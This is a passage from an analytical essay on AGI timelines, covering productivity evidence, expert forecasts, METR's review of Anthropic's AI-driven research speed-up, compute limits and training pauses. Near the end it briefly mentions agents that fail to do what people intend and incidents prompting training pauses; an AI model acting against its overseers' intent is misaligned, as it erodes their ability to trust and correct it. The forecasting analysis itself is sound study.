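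Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what AI can do, because the price of a service depends on competition as well as its value. If several companies offered AI workers that could each do a $50,000 job using $500 of computing, competition might push the price down towards $500. At that price, replacing every knowledge worker would bring in only 1% of their wages, or $300 billion, which is little more than twice the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. In practice, a shortage of chips would probably keep the price much higher at first, and firms would buy far more work once it was cheap.

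Employers' behaviour is better evidence of what AI can do than AI companies' sales are. Firms still pay knowledge workers tens of trillions of dollars a year, and they would have little reason to if a machine could do the same jobs for 1% of the cost.

### Electricity, computers and the J-curve

Economists who expect large gains from AI later usually point to earlier technologies. The economic historian Paul David showed that electric motors provided only about 5% of the power in American factories around 1900, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened. Their share took until about 1920 to reach half. Many early adopters replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work.

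Computers also spread for years without much visible effect. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to Bank Underground's *Is UK productivity growth low?* (2026), manufacturing and technology services made unprecedented productivity gains in the 1990s and early 2000s as computers, the internet and business software spread. Global competition also contributed by driving weaker manufacturers out of business.

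The productivity J-curve, which Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021, explains why measured productivity may fall at first when firms adopt a new technology. To use the technology well, firms have to retrain staff, clean up their data and redesign their work. Statisticians count the hours this takes but often don't count the improved organisation as output, so productivity appears to fall. Later, when the improved organisation helps firms produce more, productivity appears to rise faster than it really does.

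Suppose a firm's 100 workers each produce £100,000 of goods a year, or £10 million in total. One year, ten of them stop producing goods and redesign the firm's processes for AI, so measured output falls to £9 million. The next year all 100 return to production and each produces 10% more than before, so output rises to £11 million. The statistics show a 10% fall and then a 22% rise, although the redesign made the workers 10% more productive.

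Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, expects AI to follow a J-curve. But he has said that rapid improvement in the models does not show how soon productivity will rise, which he called "an open question" (quoted in Bruce, 2026, *BoE's Bailey says AI productivity boost may take time to emerge*). Mary Daly, who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, is similarly uncertain in *The AI Moment?* (Daly, 2026) and advises watching for early signs in the data and in businesses.

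The J-curve has two weaknesses as a defence of AI. First, a technology that will never pay off also starts with high costs and no visible gains, so a disappointing productivity figure cannot show that a boom is coming. Second, unmeasured investment can explain only a limited amount of missing productivity growth. If AI had made the economy 10% more productive and the statistics showed no gain, firms would have to be devoting roughly a tenth of their output to reorganising themselves, which is hard to believe when their executives use AI for an hour and a half a week.

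AI may spread faster than electricity or computers did, because most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection. Haskel told MNI that he had changed his mind about how quickly AI is likely to be adopted since leaving the Bank in 2024. He now sees AI as a new method of innovation as well as a technology with many uses.

Capable agents have also had very little time to affect the economy. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but Karpathy thought coding agents barely worked before December 2025. The four-country survey finished in January 2026 and asked about the previous three years, so such agents were available for almost none of that period. The Bank's latest figures for British industries end in June 2026, so they cover only about six months with these agents. That is probably too short for firms to reorganise their work, as factories had to do when they bought electric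 motors.

### The claim of "zero financial payoff"

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, wrote in October 2026 that AI had "delivered zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech", as quoted in TechRadar's *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms*. He compared seven technology giants, including Microsoft and Nvidia, with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Revenue per worker had climbed to about $780,000 at the seven but stayed flat at around $525,000 at the rest. Profit margins were nearly 30% at the seven and about 10% at the others.

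These figures show that most large companies have not become noticeably more profitable, which agrees with the executives' reports, but they are much weaker evidence that AI has had no effect. Slok did not compare firms that use AI heavily with similar firms that don't, and an average over 493 companies could easily hide gains at a few dozen. The technology giants' success does not show that using AI is profitable either, since Nvidia, for example, makes its money by selling chips to AI companies.

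Profit margins and revenue per worker can also fail to reflect real gains. Suppose a firm whose only cost is wages uses AI to do the same work with 5% fewer people, and its competitors do too. If competition then forces it to cut prices by 5%, its revenue also falls by 5%, so its revenue per worker and profit margin don't change, although its customers now pay less for the same product.

Slok's own explanation only partly supports the view that AGI is distant. He thinks AI lacks an understanding of trust, culture and unwritten rules. But in another note, described in The Decoder's *Apollo economist warns AI profit gains outside tech…*, he says that privacy rules and the need to overhaul processes could delay gains in industries such as banking and healthcare. He also writes for investors, and his main concern is whether profits will arrive soon enough to justify the price of AI shares, which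 could be badly overpriced even if AGI were three years away.

### What small effects can show

The economic evidence rules out the possibility that firms have been using AGI widely for some time. If AGI had already taken over a tenth of all work at half the previous cost, the formula for tasks and savings implies that productivity would have risen by about 5%. British firms report a gain of about 0.5%. A 5% gain over three years would also be large enough to stand out from errors of the size that Britain's statistics office has just corrected.

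The same evidence is much less useful for predicting when someone will build AGI, because today's productivity figures would be the same even if a company were going to release a perfect AI worker tomorrow.

A sceptic might answer that AGI is unlikely to arrive all at once, so if systems were getting close, they should already be able to do large parts of many jobs, and their economic effects should be growing steadily. This would be a good argument if AI's value rose in step with its abilities, but much of the gain may come only when systems acquire the last few abilities. The effects that British firms report have also grown, although from a very low level.

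In forecasts that put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the decisive progress also happens inside a few companies. If 20,000 AI researchers each became ten times as productive, it would be like hiring another 180,000 researchers, or about 0.1% of the American workforce. The change would barely show up in national statistics, even if it halved the time needed to build AGI.

A sceptic who concludes from small economic effects that AGI is distant therefore needs to argue that present systems lack certain abilities and that nobody will develop them soon. Patel relied on both claims in 2025 and gave up only the second when he shortened his forecast.

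Economic evidence will become more informative as capable agents have more time to spread. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for faster productivity growth in industries highly exposed to AI than in others, and for lasting changes in employment among the most exposed workers. New companies would provide an even better test, because they have no old processes to redesign. If agents had been cheap and widely available for five years and new companies still hired as many people as before, slow adoption would no longer be a convincing explanation for small economic effects.

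## How fast the gaps are closing

A missing ability makes AGI distant only if that ability will take a long time to develop. Forecasters who have seen much the same evidence give median dates from 2027 to 2050, partly because they disagree about the pace of progress and are predicting different things.

### Forecasts and their definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting other events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on sale to the public that can outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

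The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition. Combining the two answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. Both estimates are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

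The research group AI Impacts asks researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer is 2042. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general one. The weaker system needs to pass a few tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The stronger one also has to assemble a model car, so its date depends on robotics, which the Forecasting Research Institute leaves out.

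| Forecasters | What they are predicting | Median | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI that beats 90% of professionals in every desk job | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | No major disruption to science |
| Metaculus users | AI that passes a set of tests, including a robotics task | 2032 | None |
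| AI Futures Project | AI that a company would choose over all human researchers | 2027 | No deliberate slowdown |

Much of this spread comes from different definitions. A superhuman AI researcher has to be good at only one job, while the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI must succeed in every desk job, so a single difficult occupation could delay it. If a system had an independent 99% chance of beating the professionals in each of 200 occupations, it would have a 13% chance of beating them in all 200.

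But the AI Futures Project also forecasts a system that beats top experts at virtually everything, which is a higher standard of skill than the panel's. It puts the chance of that system arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%, whereas the panel's median expert gave AGI only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming it would arrive this century. Different definitions can't explain this difference. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and METR's report on Anthropic, but the AI Futures Project already expected much faster progress than the panel did.

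Judging by the panel's other answers, the disagreement seems to be about how long AGI will take to arrive once AI can do long software tasks. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and so apparently expected AGI 20 years later. The AI Futures Project expects a much shorter gap, because AI that can do software work can help build better AI.

*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites a survey by AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, in which 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is sometimes quoted as though it also gave a late date for AGI, but this result concerns the method rather than the date. The survey was published in March 2025, and it is unclear whether "current approaches" would include everything developers have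 added since.

### Kokotajlo's revisions

Voss's October 2026 article says that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project postponed his AGI forecast in January, although its headline makes the change look recent. By October he had already moved his forecasts earlier again. In April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. His forecasts became slightly shorter again in the summer, and in November he and his colleagues said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. These are different milestones, so the dates don't form a single series, but every revision after January moved his forecasts earlier.

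Voss also exaggerates the January revision by describing it as a move from 2027 to 2034. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, if a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 48% after that, her most likely year is 2027 but her median is 2029.

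In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus welcomed the longer forecasts and wrote that Kokotajlo was "now with me in thinking we probably won't see AGI this decade". Their agreement ended when Kokotajlo's forecast moved earlier again. A forecast that shifts by years within months is a poor basis for confidence in either direction. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed the forecasts of five kinds of expert and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, but that none was especially reliable.

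### How earlier predictions turned out

Forecasts of AI's test results and mathematical achievements have often been too low. In 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year from 2026. AI reached that milestone in 2026, if the Riemann proof holds up under the Clay Institute's slower process.

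That proof was 17.4 million lines long when Alpöge announced it, and Anthropic soon used Claude to cut it to 76,000, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. That is still far too long for most mathematicians to read, but the reduction shows how quickly an objection to an AI result can become outdated.

The panel was also too cautious about time horizons. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

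People who follow AI more closely made similar mistakes. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, who had answered Patel's essay on learning, expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The METR staff who investigated Anthropic had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

Predictions about what agents would do at work have tended to be too optimistic. Brockman called 2025 the year of agents, but by Karpathy's account coding agents barely worked until that December. In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its scenario, *AI 2027*, and estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the predicted speed. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that early 2026 would be about automating coding, and that leading Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones. It also predicted that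 China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened. The forecasters also concluded that they had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research when they wrote the scenario.

By November their assessment had changed. Zvi quotes Lifland as saying that, if METR was right about Anthropic, AI was already speeding up research by an amount that *AI 2027* had placed five months later. The scenario could therefore have placed some developments too early and others too late.

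Sceptics have repeatedly underestimated how well AI systems would score on tests, and companies have said agents were ready for work before they were. This record gives some reason to expect AI systems to do well on the next benchmark sooner than most experts predict. It is weaker evidence about when an agent will be able to keep a job for a year, because no forecast of that kind has resolved yet.

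### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading it. The company found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

If Claude did that 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74), not twice as fast. Any larger gain has to come from Claude helping people with the work they lead themselves.

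METR's November report put the increase at about twofold, which was closer to Anthropic's own estimate than Anthropic's public risk report suggested. The public report, released in August, said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version had a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The difference matters because Anthropic has promised to treat a large enough acceleration as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risks from the July models were low but said it was plausible that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

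METR's main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to calculate this gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

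The estimate also relies on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped with Claude Mythos but otherwise continued at the old rate.

METR is confident that Anthropic did not achieve this acceleration by increasing its training compute faster than before. According to Infobae, METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but is very uncertain about that figure. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI's contribution is a speed-up of about 1.7 times. METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

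The companies supply nearly all the evidence on this question and have an interest in the answer. OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a small and badly framed staff survey. METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it free use of their models. But it could examine only what Anthropic showed it, and nobody has published a comparable outside study of OpenAI or Google.

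### From a speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project has a simple way to turn such estimates into a forecast. Let u be how many times as fast AI makes programmers at a leading AI company. The project assumes that u − 1, the extra speed, doubles at regular intervals of T months. The time until u reaches a target U is then

T × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in the summer were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. At that rate, an Automated Coder would arrive in about 21 months, or roughly the spring of 2028. The table shows how the date changes with the estimates.

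| Speed-up now | Doubling time of the extra speed | Time until a 20-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times (Kokotajlo's lower bound, from METR's second trial) | 5 months | 44 months |
| 1.2 times (upper figure he takes from that trial) | 5 months | 33 months |
| 2 times (his median) | 5 months | 21 months |
| 4 times (Anthropic staff survey, April 2026) | 3.5 months | 9 months |

Even the most cautious starting point gives less than four years, because the formula assumes that the extra speed keeps doubling. The evidence for that assumption is weak. It comes mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, but the two surveys selected people differently. Kokotajlo partly allowed for this by choosing a longer doubling time than the surveys implied.

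The project got similar dates by extrapolating time horizons and AI companies' revenue instead. Kokotajlo found this encouraging, but the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

### Whether the speed-up would feed on itself

Faster progress brings AGI closer, but the shortest forecasts also require progress to keep speeding up. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability requires k times as much research as the one before, because the easiest ideas are found first, but also makes research m times as fast. Each doubling then takes k/m times as long as the last, so progress keeps speeding up only if m is greater than k.

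If the first doubling takes 12 months, k is 1.5 and m is 2, the next takes nine months and the one after that just under seven. Added together, all the later doublings would fit within four years of the start:

12 / (1 − 1.5/2) = 48 months

Infinite progress in four years is impossible, so something would have to stop the process, but it could go a long way first. If k is 2 and m is 1.5 instead, the doublings take 12, 16 and then 21 months, so progress slows down even though AI still helps with the research.

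Anthropic's doubled pace is compatible with either case, because estimating k and m would take several rounds of measurement rather than one increase. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its opinion changed several times during the investigation and it has little confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Zvi.

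Choosing good experiments is one likely bottleneck. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, cited by the AI Futures Project, suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches expert humans at choosing experiments for tasks with checkable answers. Agents chose badly on the two open-ended questions that Kirgis and colleagues set, although those tests mostly used an older model. So m could be high if, as Patel suspects, most AI research is checkable.

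Naam objects more directly, arguing that the best evidence is the length of the tasks agents can complete inside AI companies. He says OpenAI's own data show that this length, measured at 80% success, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. He thinks benchmarks exaggerate progress because they include only tasks that a program can mark, whereas real research is messier.

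This is good evidence against reading a METR time horizon as the length of research project an agent can take over. It is weaker evidence that progress has been slow, because people give better agents harder tasks, so the success rate on delegated work can stay flat even as agents improve. Repeating a fixed set of real research tasks with each new model would avoid this problem. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, because it has not published enough detail, so he and METR are mostly describing different companies.

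### Limits on computing power

Patel and Ord have both argued that AI cannot keep improving through ever more computing power. In 2025 Patel estimated that training compute was growing more than fourfold a year, and thought that limits on chips, electricity and money would all prevent this from continuing beyond about 2030. Ord expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027.

The arithmetic supports them. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on computing this year and wants to quadruple its computing every year. If prices stayed the same, it would be spending about $2.6 trillion a year after four years. If each dollar bought 40% more computing every year, it would still be spending about $670 billion a year by then, and its rivals would be trying to buy the same chips.

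For this reason, Patel had thought AGI was much more likely to arrive before 2030 than in later years. If it has not arrived by then, it could take a very long time.

Reinforcement learning may reach its limits sooner. Developers could at first expand it cheaply because it was a small part of the total cost. If pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs one, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to only 110. A second tenfold increase raises the total to 200, and a third raises it to 1,100.

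Ord also argues that this kind of training teaches a model little for the computing it uses. A mark of right or wrong carries, on average, at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, where p is the model's chance of success. That is one bit when p is 50% and about 0.08 bits when p is 1%. A model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens to earn this one mark, whereas in pretraining it can learn something from every token. Developers can reduce the problem by marking intermediate steps or choosing tasks of suitable difficulty, but long jobs with uncertain outcomes remain expensive to learn from. Those include many of the jobs that agents still do badly.

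The main reply is that better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same computing power. Suppose that each year computing power grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 12 times. If a chip shortage cut growth in computing power to 1.5 times a year, the combined gain would fall to 4.5 times. But if AI also doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, each year would bring two threefold improvements in efficiency, and the combined gain would be 13.5 times, more than before the shortage. METR's finding that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute suggests that something like this is possible.

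However, researchers need computing power to find better algorithms, because they have to test their ideas, and some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one. A million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would spend much of their time waiting for experiments. In the summer, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model to allow for the training needed before a new algorithm produces a better AI, which made very rapid progress less likely in its forecasts. A shortage of chips would probably slow AI research done by AI, though perhaps less than it slows training.

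### The training pauses

Developers can also slow down deliberately. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After another incident in September, it paused all other training and tool use involving its most capable models. Anthropic stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

Pauses of a few weeks have little effect on a forecast measured in years. A six-week delay, such as the one Anthropic announced for its next model, would move a forecast date from mid-2027 to late summer, or perhaps less, because researchers can do other work in the meantime. Anthropic's rule of waiting 14 days before using a new model in research would delay that research by at most eight weeks a year if it released four models a year, and by less in practice because staff could keep using the old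 ones.

A long pause across the whole industry would matter much more, and forecasters treat this possibility differently. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically possible. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance before 2030 on that assumption, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, would put the overall chance at 42%. The Metaculus forecasts already include the risk of a slowdown, so part of the gap between the two groups may reflect this political risk rather than disagreement about the technology.

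The agents' own faults could also cause longer delays. Halstead, one of the AI Futures forecasters, thinks poor judgement and failure to do what people intend may become the main obstacle to an Automated Coder. If agents became more skilled faster than they became more trustworthy, companies would have to keep checking their work or restricting what they could do, and the speed-up would level off. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra may be an early case of this.
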